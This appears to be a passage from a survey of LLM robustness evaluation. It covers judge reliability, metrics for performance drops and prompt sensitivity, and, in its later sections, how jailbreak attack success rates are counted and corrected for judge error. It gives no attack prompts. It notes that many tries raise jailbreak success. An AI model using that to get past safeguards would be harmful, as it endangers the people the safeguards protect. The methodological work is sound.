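Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness*, tested whether giving the judge a rubric that says exactly what to look for prevents such misses. They used HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, and WildBench, which covers general requests. They took answers that a judge had already scored and damaged a growing share of the sentences in one of three ways: reversing their meaning, deleting them, or adding irrelevant text. A sound grading system should lower the score each time.

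Reversing the meaning had the clearest effect, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter. The difference may be smaller than it appears, because if the slopes are changes in a score from 0 to 1, a HealthBench answer that started at 0.5 would also need about a third of its sentences reversed to lose a quarter of its score.

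Whether a judge should penalise irrelevant text heavily is also debatable. An answer that gives sound medical advice and then goes off topic still contains the advice, so a rubric that lists only required facts will give it full marks. But a robustness benchmark needs to detect when typos make a model ramble, and such a rubric would not. *RubricRobustness* recommends testing a grading system for failures like this before trusting its scores.

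A judge's verdict may also depend too little on what the criterion says. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations without changing the answers. The verdict flipped for only 16.8% of answers from a Gemma model and 32.2% of those from a Llama model. The ideal rate is probably below 100%, because an answer that never mentions a drug's dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose". Some of the reversed criteria may also have been faulty despite a manual check, since a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them. Even so, rates this low suggest that the judge often relied on a general impression of the answer.

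Some faults lie in the rubric itself. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) describe eight kinds, grouped under reliability, content validity and the consequences of using the rubric. A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still miss a decline in quality that no criterion covers.

### Treating the judge like an exam

A judge can also fail by giving almost the same rating to good and bad answers. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, look for this with a statistical method from educational testing. In an exam, the method estimates students' abilities and the properties of the questions together. Here the answers take the place of students, and different versions of the judge's prompt take the place of exam questions. The model assumes that

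*P*(rating of at least *k*) = σ(α(θ − β*ₖ*)),

where σ is the curve that turned reward scores into probabilities. The hidden quality of the answer is θ, which is the same for every version of the prompt. Each version has its own α, which measures how sharply the ratings separate good answers from bad ones, and its own β*ₖ*, the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving at least *k*.

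The researchers tested seven judges with an original prompt and three altered versions, which added typos, added line breaks or replaced five words with synonyms. They then calculated two diagnostics:

- **Marginal reliability** is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between answers, as opposed to uncertainty in the estimates. They accept values of at least 0.7.
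- **Prompt consistency** starts from how widely quality varies among answers with the same rating. It measures how much this spread differs between versions of the prompt, relative to its average. Lower is better, and they accept values up to 0.1.

No judge passed both tests on every criterion. GPT-4o did well when rating the relevance of summaries, with a reliability of 0.92 and a consistency of 0.05 (lower is better). When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the complexity of responses, its reliability was good, at 0.87, but its consistency was very poor, at 1.08. For the understandability of chat replies, no judge had a reliability above 0.53, so at least 47% of the apparent variation in quality was uncertainty.

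The consistency figure can miss a uniform shift in ratings. Suppose a typo in the instructions makes a judge lower every rating by one point. Answers that shared a rating before still share one, so the spread within each rating stays the same and the judge looks perfectly consistent. The measure in *JudgeSense* would show no agreement between the same judge's ratings under the two instructions. Such a shift is harmless if the instructions never change during a benchmark, but it would invalidate a comparison of grades from two benchmarks.

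The two studies also seem to conflict on rating scales. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a five-point scale made verdicts less stable than a two-way choice. Choi and colleagues found that moving from three points to five improved reliability. For the naturalness of chat replies, reliability rose from 0.57–0.87, depending on the judge, to 0.91–0.95. Seven points gave no consistent further gain. Both findings make sense, because a finer scale records more about quality but leaves more borderline cases between neighbouring ratings. One-point changes matter little when a benchmark averages grades over many answers, so such a benchmark will usually benefit from five points. A benchmark that counts changed verdicts, as TrustGen does, will record many of those changes as failures.

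More detailed instructions improved consistency in many cases. Combining them with a request to reason step by step improved GPT-4o's figure for naturalness from 0.28 to 0.01. But GPT-4o-mini did worse with the combination (0.47) than with detailed instructions alone (0.21). Consistent ratings can also be wrong. On the text tasks, the judges' ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.2 to 0.5.

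### How judge errors change a robustness score

A judge can react to differences that don't matter, or miss differences that do. For benchmarks that average grades, a simple formula shows how these errors combine:

*measured drop* = *sd* + *b*,

where *d* is the real fall in quality, *s* is the share of it that the judge detects, and *b* is the average fall in grades caused by irrelevant features of the answers.

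Suppose typos make a model write shorter answers that contain the same information. If the judge favours long answers, *b* is positive and a robust model appears fragile. If the typos instead make the answers longer, *b* is negative and can hide a real loss. When the judge reacts randomly to irrelevant features, the effects mostly cancel out in an average, but they still reduce the number of ties, so they would lower a TrustGen score.

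A judge that misses differences makes models look more robust than they are. If it detects only half of the decline, a real fall of 10 points appears as 5. A very small drop on a rubric benchmark may mean that the model coped well or that the rubric didn't cover what went wrong. Evaluators can help tell these apart by having the judge score harmless rewrites and deliberately damaged versions of the benchmark's own answers, then using the scores to get rough estimates of *b* and *s*.

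Another useful check is to regrade the same answers with a second judge. Large differences usually remain, but close rankings are less reliable. *Health-SCORE* (2026) compared two systems on HealthBench and found an accuracy gain of 4.2 points with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 3.8 with o3. In *GenRubric* (2026), all three trained models still beat their untrained versions under a new judge, but the order of the three changed. When Hossain and colleagues used a second judge, two models that had differed by 0.013 points on the full benchmark changed places.

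This check works only if both judges grade the same answers. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that training raised the number of responses with full marks from 21 to 30 out of 81 under one judge, but only from 25 to 26 under another. The second judge graded newly generated responses, so the difference could come from the judge, the responses or both, as the paper acknowledges.

Agreement between two judges is only limited evidence that their grades are sound, because both may reward the same irrelevant features. Human ratings are a more independent check. Hossain and colleagues had two people grade 300 of the completed passages, and GPT-4.1-mini's grades had average rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.56 with theirs. This moderate agreement makes the model's grades better suited to comparing averages than to deciding whether a particular answer got worse.

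### Judges compared with reward models

Reward models are usually cheaper to run, since they process the text once and return a number, while a judge often writes an explanation too. But judging now costs little for many benchmarks. A study the size of TREvaL has seven models answer 1,000 questions in ten versions each, which produces 70,000 answers to grade. If each judgement takes 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, GPT-4o would grade the whole set for about $315 and Llama 4 Maverick for about $30, at the prices Dev and colleagues list. Grading with a rubric costs more if the judge checks each criterion separately, and paying experts to write the rubric can cost far more than the computing.

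Reward models are also more repeatable. They don't choose words at random, so the same text gets the same score apart from tiny differences in computation. In *JudgeSense*, agreement between repeated verdicts ranged from 63% to 100%, although it was at least 99% in a third of the judge-task combinations. A repeatable scorer isn't necessarily robust, though, and reWordBench showed that a reward model can give very different scores to two versions of an answer that mean the same thing.

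The provider of a commercial judge can update the model without changing its name. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that such an update could shift all their results and that they would have no way to detect it. Researchers can avoid this by using a downloadable judge or reward model and keeping a copy.

Judges are easier to inspect than reward functions trained on preferences, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe as opaque in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A score of 40.8 alone doesn't show what was wrong with an answer. A judge can explain its verdict, but the explanation may not match the grade. Dev and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge in their tests of agents because its scores were often inconsistent with its written reasoning. Rubric verdicts are easier to verify because a person can check each criterion against the answer without relying on the judge's explanation.

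## Turning scores into a measure of robustness

After grading, each model has a grid of results, with a row for every item and a column for every wording. Evaluators then reduce the grid to one or two numbers. They can do this in many reasonable ways, two of which can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Three ways to measure a drop

The simplest summary is the absolute drop, which is the clean score minus the perturbed score. The performance drop rate divides that difference by the clean score. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, propose a third measure based on Cohen's *h*, a standard statistic for comparing two proportions. With scores written as fractions between 0 and 1, the normalised version is

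*h* = (2/π)(arcsin √*clean* − arcsin √*perturbed*).

It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value here means a loss. Ackerman and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their losses are negative. The table applies all three measures to two imaginary models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Perturbed accuracy | 81% | 44% |
| Absolute drop | 9 points | 6 points |
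| Performance drop rate | 10% | 12% |
| Normalised *h* | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Model A looks more robust by drop rate, and model B looks more robust by the other two measures.

The absolute drop is the number of extra failures per 100 prompts. It tends to favour weak models, which have fewer correct answers to lose. The drop rate divides this drop by the clean score, so the same drop in points looks smaller for a strong model. Cohen's *h* gives extra weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where scores vary less by chance. A fall of 9 points gives an *h* of 0.08 from 90% but only 0.06 from 50%. By this measure, model A's fall is more serious, since its error rate almost doubled, from 10% to 19%.

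The drop rate also needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Accuracy has one, unlike TREvaL's reward scores, but random guessing on an exam with four options scores about 25%. Above that level, model A loses 9 of its 65 points (14%) and model B loses 6 of its 25 (24%).

Ackerman and colleagues have two other objections to the drop rate. The first is that it treats gains and losses unequally. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a "drop" of −700%. Normalised *h* gives 0.5 and −0.5 for the same two changes. The second is that the drop rate is undefined when the clean score is zero and the perturbed score isn't.

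The second problem is the important one in their own study, because they calculate the drop rate for each item before averaging, and each clean answer is either right or wrong. In one of their examples, Llama2-chat-13B wrongly said that the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. It answered correctly when the question was in capitals and when it had a capital "I" but no question mark, but wrongly on the other three variants. The item's score rose from 0 on the clean question to an average of 0.4 on the variants. Because the clean score was 0, the item has no drop rate, and studies that average over items leave such cases out.

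Leaving out questions whose relative drop is undefined can make a model's accuracy seem to fall when it hasn't. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right. After a perturbation, it gets 10 of those wrong and 10 of the others right, so its accuracy is still 50%. The relative drop is undefined for the 10 questions it newly gets right, because their original score was zero. The average over the remaining 90 is a drop of 11%. Calculating the rate from the total scores avoids this problem.

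*h* has the advantage of established rules of thumb. The usual threshold for a small difference is 0.2, or about 0.06 after dividing by π, so model A's loss counts as small and model B's as negligible. But these thresholds are conventions, and they don't reflect how much harm a wrong answer does.

### The worst prompt and the spread

With many perturbations, evaluators can report the worst one:

*worst-case drop* = clean score − lowest score under any perturbation.

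A worst-case measure suits people who need a guarantee, but it doesn't show how common bad prompts are. It can also hide improvements. In Brittlebench, all three kinds of paraphrase raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, by 1.78 to 3.23 points. Romanou and colleagues still report a worst-case drop of 0.00, apparently because they count the clean prompt as one of the conditions. They also report the range, the highest score minus the lowest, which is 3.23 points here and does show that the paraphrases had an effect.

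Evaluators can look for the worst wording of the whole test or of each item, and the results can differ greatly. Suppose a test has two items and two wordings, and the model fails the first item only in the first wording and the second item only in the second. The model scores 50% with either wording of the whole test, but 0% if evaluators use the worst wording of each item. RobustAlpacaEval uses the worst wording of each item, which is one reason its worst scores are so low.

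The standard deviation of the scores across prompts uses all the results instead of just the highest and lowest. Like the range, it treats better and worse scores alike and doesn't require choosing one wording as the "clean" one. It measures only consistency, so a model that scores 5% with every prompt gets a perfect result.

### Matching the summary to its use

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on why someone is testing the model. They propose several for a model tested on one task with many templates:

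- **Maximum performance** is the score with the best template. It suits a developer who will build one fixed template into a product and can search for a good one.
- **Average performance** is the mean score over all templates. They recommend it to companies that present a new model, because it shows how the model copes with instructions that nobody has tuned for it.
- **Combined performance** is for choosing a model to run a chatbot or a platform with many tasks. It multiplies the maximum by a "saturation" score:

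*saturation* = 1 − (*maximum* − *average*),
*combined* = *saturation* × *maximum*.

On one LMENTRY task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum performance among 16 models, at 0.74, but their average performances were only 0.17 and 0.15. Their combined scores are therefore 0.32 and 0.30. A model with a maximum of 0.50 and an average of 0.45 would score higher, at 0.48.

The task was to say which of two words rhymes with a third, so guessing should score about 0.50. Averages this low suggest that many templates led the models to reply in a form the scoring program rejected, or to choose neither word. In a smaller test of OpenAI models, text-davinci-002's score on such questions rose from 0.08 to 0.85 when a colon replaced the comma before the two words. An average over templates includes failures to answer in an accepted form as well as any failures to find the rhyme.

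The maximum has the opposite bias. It tends to overstate accuracy, because the best-scoring template owes part of its score to luck. Mizrahi and colleagues scored each template on 100 items and had about 240 templates per LMENTRY task. If a model's true accuracy were 50% with every template and chance errors were independent across templates, its best template would be expected to score about 64%. The researchers advise developers to check the best-scoring template on new items.

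The combined score can rise when a model's best result gets worse. If Vicuna's best template had scored 0.60 instead of 0.74 and its average had stayed at 0.15, its combined score would have risen from 0.30 to 0.33, because the formula heavily penalises the gap between maximum and average. Reporting the maximum and the average separately avoids this problem and loses no information.

Mizrahi and colleagues also measure how typical a benchmark's original template is. They take the score with that template, subtract the average score over all templates, and divide by the standard deviation across templates. Alpaca-13B's original score was more than one standard deviation above its average on seven of ten LMENTRY tasks. A drop measured from such a high score would be inflated, as the drops in PromptRobust probably are.

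### Changes that cancel out

Most of these summaries average over items before they compare wordings, so gains and losses can cancel out, as they did across the templates that Hua and colleagues tested. In the *perturber* example, swapping "of" for "off" turned a right answer into a wrong one. If the same swap turned a wrong answer to another question into a right one, the average would not move at all. In general,

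*change in accuracy* = share of answers that become right − share that become wrong.

Results from Faghih and colleagues show that a small change in accuracy can hide many changed answers. GPT-3.5 answered 219 of 419 TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording. When the researchers took its most common verdict across the paraphrases of each question, 29 correct answers became wrong and 31 wrong ones became right. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, although 60 answers, or 14%, had changed.

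The near balance is expected if the original wording is no easier than the paraphrases, because a model is then as likely to fail on the original and succeed on a paraphrase as the reverse. A change in average accuracy therefore mainly shows whether the original wording was easier or harder than the paraphrases. It can be close to zero even for a model whose answers depend heavily on wording.

Ackerman and colleagues measure these changes by taking the absolute value of each item's *h* before averaging. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama3-70B's accuracy fell from 37% to 33%. Its average loss was 0.04, but its average absolute change was 0.15. Flan-T5-XXL had an average loss of 0.00 and an average absolute change of 0.06, the lowest of the seven models on that set. But it answered only 13% of the questions correctly, and a question that a model gets wrong in every wording counts as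 no change.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, go further and give the original wording no special role. For each item they compare every pair of wordings:

*S*ᵢ = average of |*Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*b*)| over all pairs of wordings *a* and *b*,

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a quality score between 0 and 1 on open questions. The average of *S*ᵢ over all items is the PromptSensiScore. For right-or-wrong questions it has a plain meaning: the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of the same item lead to different verdicts. Zhuo and colleagues generally treat a score below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness.

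The study tested eight open models with 12 templates for each of four datasets, which covered common sense, school science, competition maths and programming. The templates were plain requests, role-play, emotional appeals and requirements for the output. Llama3-70B was the most robust overall, but size did not reliably predict robustness, since three Qwen1.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters had similar scores. Robustness also varied by task. Qwen1.5-14B was robust on common-sense questions but the least robust of the eight on maths.

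On three of the datasets, models with higher accuracy had lower sensitivity, partly because high accuracy limits how high the sensitivity score can go. A model that gets 96% of answers right has few wrong answers that could differ from the rest, so with 12 templates its score can't exceed 0.084. It passes the 0.1 test however its errors are distributed, and so does a model that is wrong 96% of the time. The score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy.

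The evidence about worked examples is less open to this objection. On ARC-Challenge, adding examples to the prompt made four Qwen1.5 models less sensitive without improving their accuracy much, and the first example helped the most. Zhuo and colleagues also found that models were less sensitive when they gave the right answer a higher probability, as one would expect if small changes in wording mostly affect answers that were only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

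On open questions, noise in the judge's grades also raises the score, because absolute differences can't cancel out.

### Brittlebench's variance decomposition

Romanou and colleagues start from the same grid of right and wrong answers and ask how much of the variation in it comes from wording. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of wordings in which the model gets item *i* right. The total variance of the grid then splits exactly into two parts:

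*item variance* = variance of *p*ᵢ across items,
*prompt variance* = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ),
*brittleness score* = *prompt variance* / (*item variance* + *prompt variance*).

Item variance is high when some questions are consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard. Prompt variance is high when the model gets the same question right in some wordings and wrong in others. Suppose a test has four items:

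| Item | Right in | *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of wordings | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0% | 0 |

The average accuracy is 62.5%. The item variance is 0.172 and the prompt variance is 0.25/4, or 0.063, so the brittleness score is 0.063/0.234 = 0.27.

Prompt variance is closely related to the PromptSensiScore. Doubling the variance gives the chance that two random wordings lead to different verdicts, apart from a small correction for the number of wordings. Here that chance is 12.5%, because the wordings disagree half the time on one item in four.

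To score a model on several exams, Romanou and colleagues divide the sum of the prompt variances by the sum of the total variances. The score was roughly one half for most of the open-weight models, large and small, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Llama-3.3-70B averaged about 64% accuracy over the clean prompt and the 15 perturbations. At that accuracy, a score of one half would mean that two random wordings would give different results on roughly 23% of questions.

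That is far more instability than you would expect from the accuracy figures. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy across those 16 conditions has a standard deviation of only 2.6 points, or a variance of about 0.0007, while a brittleness score of one half implies a prompt variance of about 0.115. The comparison is rough because it treats six exams as one, but almost all of the prompt variance must still come from chance or from individual answers changing in both directions, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

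The scores for individual exams are harder to interpret. The formula adds up the variation within each model and never compares one model with another, so the high scores for MMLU and GPQA can't establish Romanou and colleagues' suggestion that these exams now separate models mainly by their robustness. The scores could also be high because models are unsure of many answers on these exams, so small changes lead them to answer differently.

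### Why the ratio can mislead

The brittleness score is a share, so it also depends on how much the items differ in difficulty. Suppose a model answers each item correctly in 95% of its wordings. The items are equally difficult for it, so the item variance is zero and the brittleness score is 1, the highest possible, even though the model is wrong only 5% of the time. A second model always answers half the items correctly, and answers each of the rest correctly in only half of its wordings. It is much less dependable, with an average accuracy of 75%, but its brittleness score is lower, at 0.67.

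The same thing happens with real models. Faghih and colleagues publish enough detail to calculate approximate brittleness scores for the school maths problems in GSM8K.

| | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy across paraphrases | 89.7% | 58.3% |
| Chance that two wordings get different verdicts | 8% | 23% |
| Brittleness score | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Rewording changes Qwen3-0.6B's verdicts almost three times as often as GPT-4.1's, but the two models' brittleness scores are nearly equal. GPT-4.1 gets most of the problems right, so its total variance is small and even a modest prompt variance is a large share of it. Prompt variance or the disagreement rate is more informative for comparing models than the ratio of prompt variance to total variance.

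Both also miss changes from one wrong answer to another, a limitation that Romanou and colleagues acknowledge. Faghih and colleagues measured the chance that two wordings of a GSM8K question gave different results. For Qwen3-0.6B, it was 23% when they compared only whether each answer was correct, and 42% when they compared the final numbers. For GPT-4.1, which is rarely wrong, it rose only from 8% to 10%.

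The prompt variance also includes random variation, because Romanou and colleagues ran each wording of each item only once. Repeated runs would make it possible to split the variance into differences between items, between wordings, and between runs of the same wording. A single run can't separate the last two, and Romanou and colleagues describe their prompt variance as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

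The upper limit can be far too high. Suppose that over many runs a model gets an item right 80% of the time in one wording and 60% in another. The variance within the item is 0.21, of which 0.01 comes from the difference between the wordings and 0.20 from random variation between runs. If each wording were run only once, all of this variance would count as an effect of the prompt. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this problem, but commercial systems can still give different answers to the same input.

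### Strict, expected and any-wording accuracy

Faghih and colleagues propose summaries that are easier to explain to a user. Strict accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right in every wording, expected accuracy is its average accuracy over wordings, and any-wording accuracy is the share of items that it gets right in at least one wording. On the four items above, they are 50%, 62.5% and 75%. The difference between strict and any-wording accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right in some wordings but not others, here one in four.

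In their study, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. People agreed with the checks in 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs. The table shows some results on TruthfulQA, in percent.

| Model | Original wording | Strict | Expected | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2 | 44.1 | 61.3 | 75.5 |
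| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 40.2 | 55.8 | 72.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 29.8 | 51.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.7 | 16.9 | 38.6 | 63.0 |

Accuracy on the original wording is close to expected accuracy, so it is a reasonable estimate of how often a model will be right, but a poor one of how many questions the model can answer reliably. GPT-3.5 answered more than half of the questions correctly in their original wording, but it answered every wording correctly for fewer than a third of them.

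Larger Qwen3 models were generally more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's strict accuracy on TruthfulQA was 69.8%. This figure is only loosely comparable with the one without reasoning, because it comes from 275 questions and the other from 388. The researchers accepted a verdict only when at least three of four judges agreed, which probably removed different questions in each case.

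The strict figures for the maths sets need to be read with care. GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on GSM8K is 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another. The lower figure fits the other results better. If two wordings disagree on about 8% of problems on average, at least 15% of the problems must have mixed results, because no problem can have a disagreement rate above one half. With a strict accuracy of 87.2% and an any-wording accuracy of 96.5%, only 9.3% of the problems would have mixed results.

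Strict and any-wording accuracy also depend on the number of paraphrases. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting an item right in each wording, it will be right in all of 8 wordings 66% of the time, but in all of 20 only 36% of the time. Any-wording accuracy rises with the number of paraphrases because each one gives the model another chance to be right, while expected accuracy does not systematically rise or fall.

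Faghih and colleagues interpret any-wording accuracy as a measure of what a model knows but can't always retrieve. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model has to produce the answer itself. That is true if the model guesses from thousands of cities, but it may have narrowed the answer down to two. If it picks between those two at random for each wording, it will be right on at least one of eight wordings 99.6% of the time. Any-wording accuracy is therefore better understood as an upper limit on what the model knows.

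They also tried to recover this knowledge by having the models themselves paraphrase each question before answering it. On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but mostly because they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no increase in wrong answers.

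## When two robustness scores can be compared

Two robustness scores can both be accurate and still not be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a comparison is justified, using attack success rate as its example. This is the share of adversarial attempts judged to have produced an undesired behaviour, such as compliance with a harmful request. Researchers use it to argue that one model is safer than another or that one attack method is stronger.

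Chouldechova and colleagues liken many of these arguments to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Both figures may be right, but nobody could tell from them which treatment is better.

The trial compares two different estimands. An estimand is the quantity a score is meant to estimate. The estimand of an attack success rate depends on the success criterion (which responses count as undesired), which harmful requests matter, and conditions such as the number of attempts allowed and the model's configuration. It also depends on how researchers combine several attempts at one request into a single result. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison is meaningful if the two estimands are comparable and each score validly measures its own estimand.

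### One attempt or the best of many

An attempt that succeeds 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 50 independent tries with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

For the same model and method, a paper that tries each request once would report a 5% success rate, while a paper that counts any success in 50 tries would report 92%.

Some published comparisons mix scores based on one response per request with scores based on many. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an older one 31% on the same model. For the new method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and judged the most promising one. For the older method, they generated one. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 392 succeeded.

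No formula converts a single-try rate into a best-of-many rate, or the reverse, because the average doesn't show how success varies across requests. Suppose one model always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest, while another has a 20% chance of complying with each request on every try. Both have a single-try rate of 20%, but after 50 tries the first is still at 20% and the second is at almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they varied the randomness of two Llama 2 models. The single-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

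A fair baseline gets as many tries as the attack method it is compared with. An earlier study reported a 31% success rate against Llama-2-7B-chat for unaltered requests sent once each, and 88% for the best attack method, which had about 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the model the same unaltered requests 50 times each, with high randomness, and got 83%. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but most of the attack method's apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

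Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two jailbreak methods by changing how many responses each could use per request. On the small model Vicuna-7B, the first method scored 64% with up to 25 responses, and the second scored 32% with one. When both could use up to five, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The response limit may not explain the whole reversal, because the change also left the first method with fewer starting points for its search. The researchers did not repeat the experiment to see how much the rates vary by chance.

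A best-of-many rate is reasonable to measure if attackers can keep trying. Even then, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the rate for an attacker's best configuration leaves out requests that succeed only with other configurations, and that a defender needs to know about those too.

### How judge errors change the rate

Now suppose that two papers count attempts in the same way and agree on what success means. Their scores can still mislead if the judge makes different errors on different systems. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. For single attempts,

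*observed rate* = TPR × *true rate* + FPR × (1 − *true rate*).

The table applies this to two systems that are equally safe.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 20% | 20% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Observed success rate | 22% | 34% |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge misclassifies more of its harmless responses as harmful. This can happen even if the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true rate is 50% for both systems and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%.

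Judges do make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several judges with human labels on 6,642 responses. On answers to unaltered requests, one judge was right about 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% of the time for a larger Gemma model.

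Those accuracies are so low partly because the researchers labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. People agreed with the flag for just 1,437 of them, or 22%, so the sample is full of hard cases. It also contains none of the harmful responses that that judge missed, so it can't be used to estimate the ordinary true- and false-positive rates that the formula needs.

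Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used less selective data and found that evaluators performed better. On 400 responses that included refusals, the best three of six evaluators agreed with human labels 88% to 92% of the time. A harder set of 330 responses left out refusals. The evaluator from JailbreakBench, a benchmark for attacks and defences, judged 85.5% of that set correctly, but only 64.7% of the responses it counted as successes were successes. The published figures imply that it wrongly counted about 30 responses as successes and missed about 18 real ones. These errors partly cancel, so the observed success rate would be about 26%, close to the true 22%, but they may not cancel for another model.

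### Correcting for the judge

If evaluators know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

*corrected rate* = (*observed rate* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the two systems above, the correction gives (22 − 5)/85 and (34 − 20)/70, both 20%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates.

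To estimate those error rates, people have to label some of the responses, sometimes many of them. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and it accepts 30% of the answers in the test. The corrected accuracy is zero, because this judge would accept 30% of answers even if all of them were wrong. Narrowing the interval to less than 10 points takes about 200 labelled answers, and this is a favourable case because the interval can't extend below zero. By their variance formula, labelling 100 successes and 100 failures for each system in the table would leave a margin of error of about 4 points for system A and 9 for system B, even if the judge graded unlimited responses. Labelling more failures than successes would help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate.

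Labeling responses from only one system and reusing its error rates for the other can make the comparison less accurate. If evaluators used system A's error rates to correct system B's score, they would get 34%, and the false gap between the systems would grow from 12 points to 14.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that scores from a judge model can reverse the ranking of two models, even on an ordinary exam. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the raw scores from Mistral Large as the judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero.

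The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by only about 9 points for Gemma, compared with 38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this difference, so when the difference is small, a slight mistake in the error rates causes a large one in the result. With separate error rates for each model, the correction no longer gave a wrong result with high confidence, but its interval was more than 100 points wide.

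Another method worked better. It starts with a model's accuracy on a sample of answers labelled by people, then adjusts it according to how the judge's scores on the full test differ from its scores on that sample. If the judge is poor, its scores get little weight. The method correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and the interval still missed the true value. When a judge is this poor, it is sensible to make a weaker claim or find a better judge.

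### What papers count as harmful

No correction can work until someone decides what the judge should detect. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of probing models for undesired behaviour. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the evaluating model, and 23 gave none. (Some papers did more than one of these.) In many papers, then, the criterion is whatever is built into a borrowed dataset, classifier or judge prompt.

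The researchers then gave the same 1,040 responses to each of eight evaluators drawn from these papers. The responses came from two older models, each given 520 requests using one attack method. One of the researchers also labelled every response under a written criterion. The table shows success rates in percent for some of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2 | 5.0 |
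| Absence of refusal phrases | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no verdict with stated criteria | 4.4 | 4.6 |

Llama-3 could appear to be the more robust model in a paper that used the HarmBench classifier and the less robust one in a paper that used OpenAI Moderation. The human labels show little difference between the two models.

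Some of the disagreement is over what counts as harmful. A model asked for fake news may write an obvious joke. A search for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse, while the human criterion requires that the fake news could plausibly do harm. For requests about weapons or hacking, the human criterion is stricter on the model and counts the attack as successful if the model agrees and gives steps, even if the steps wouldn't work.

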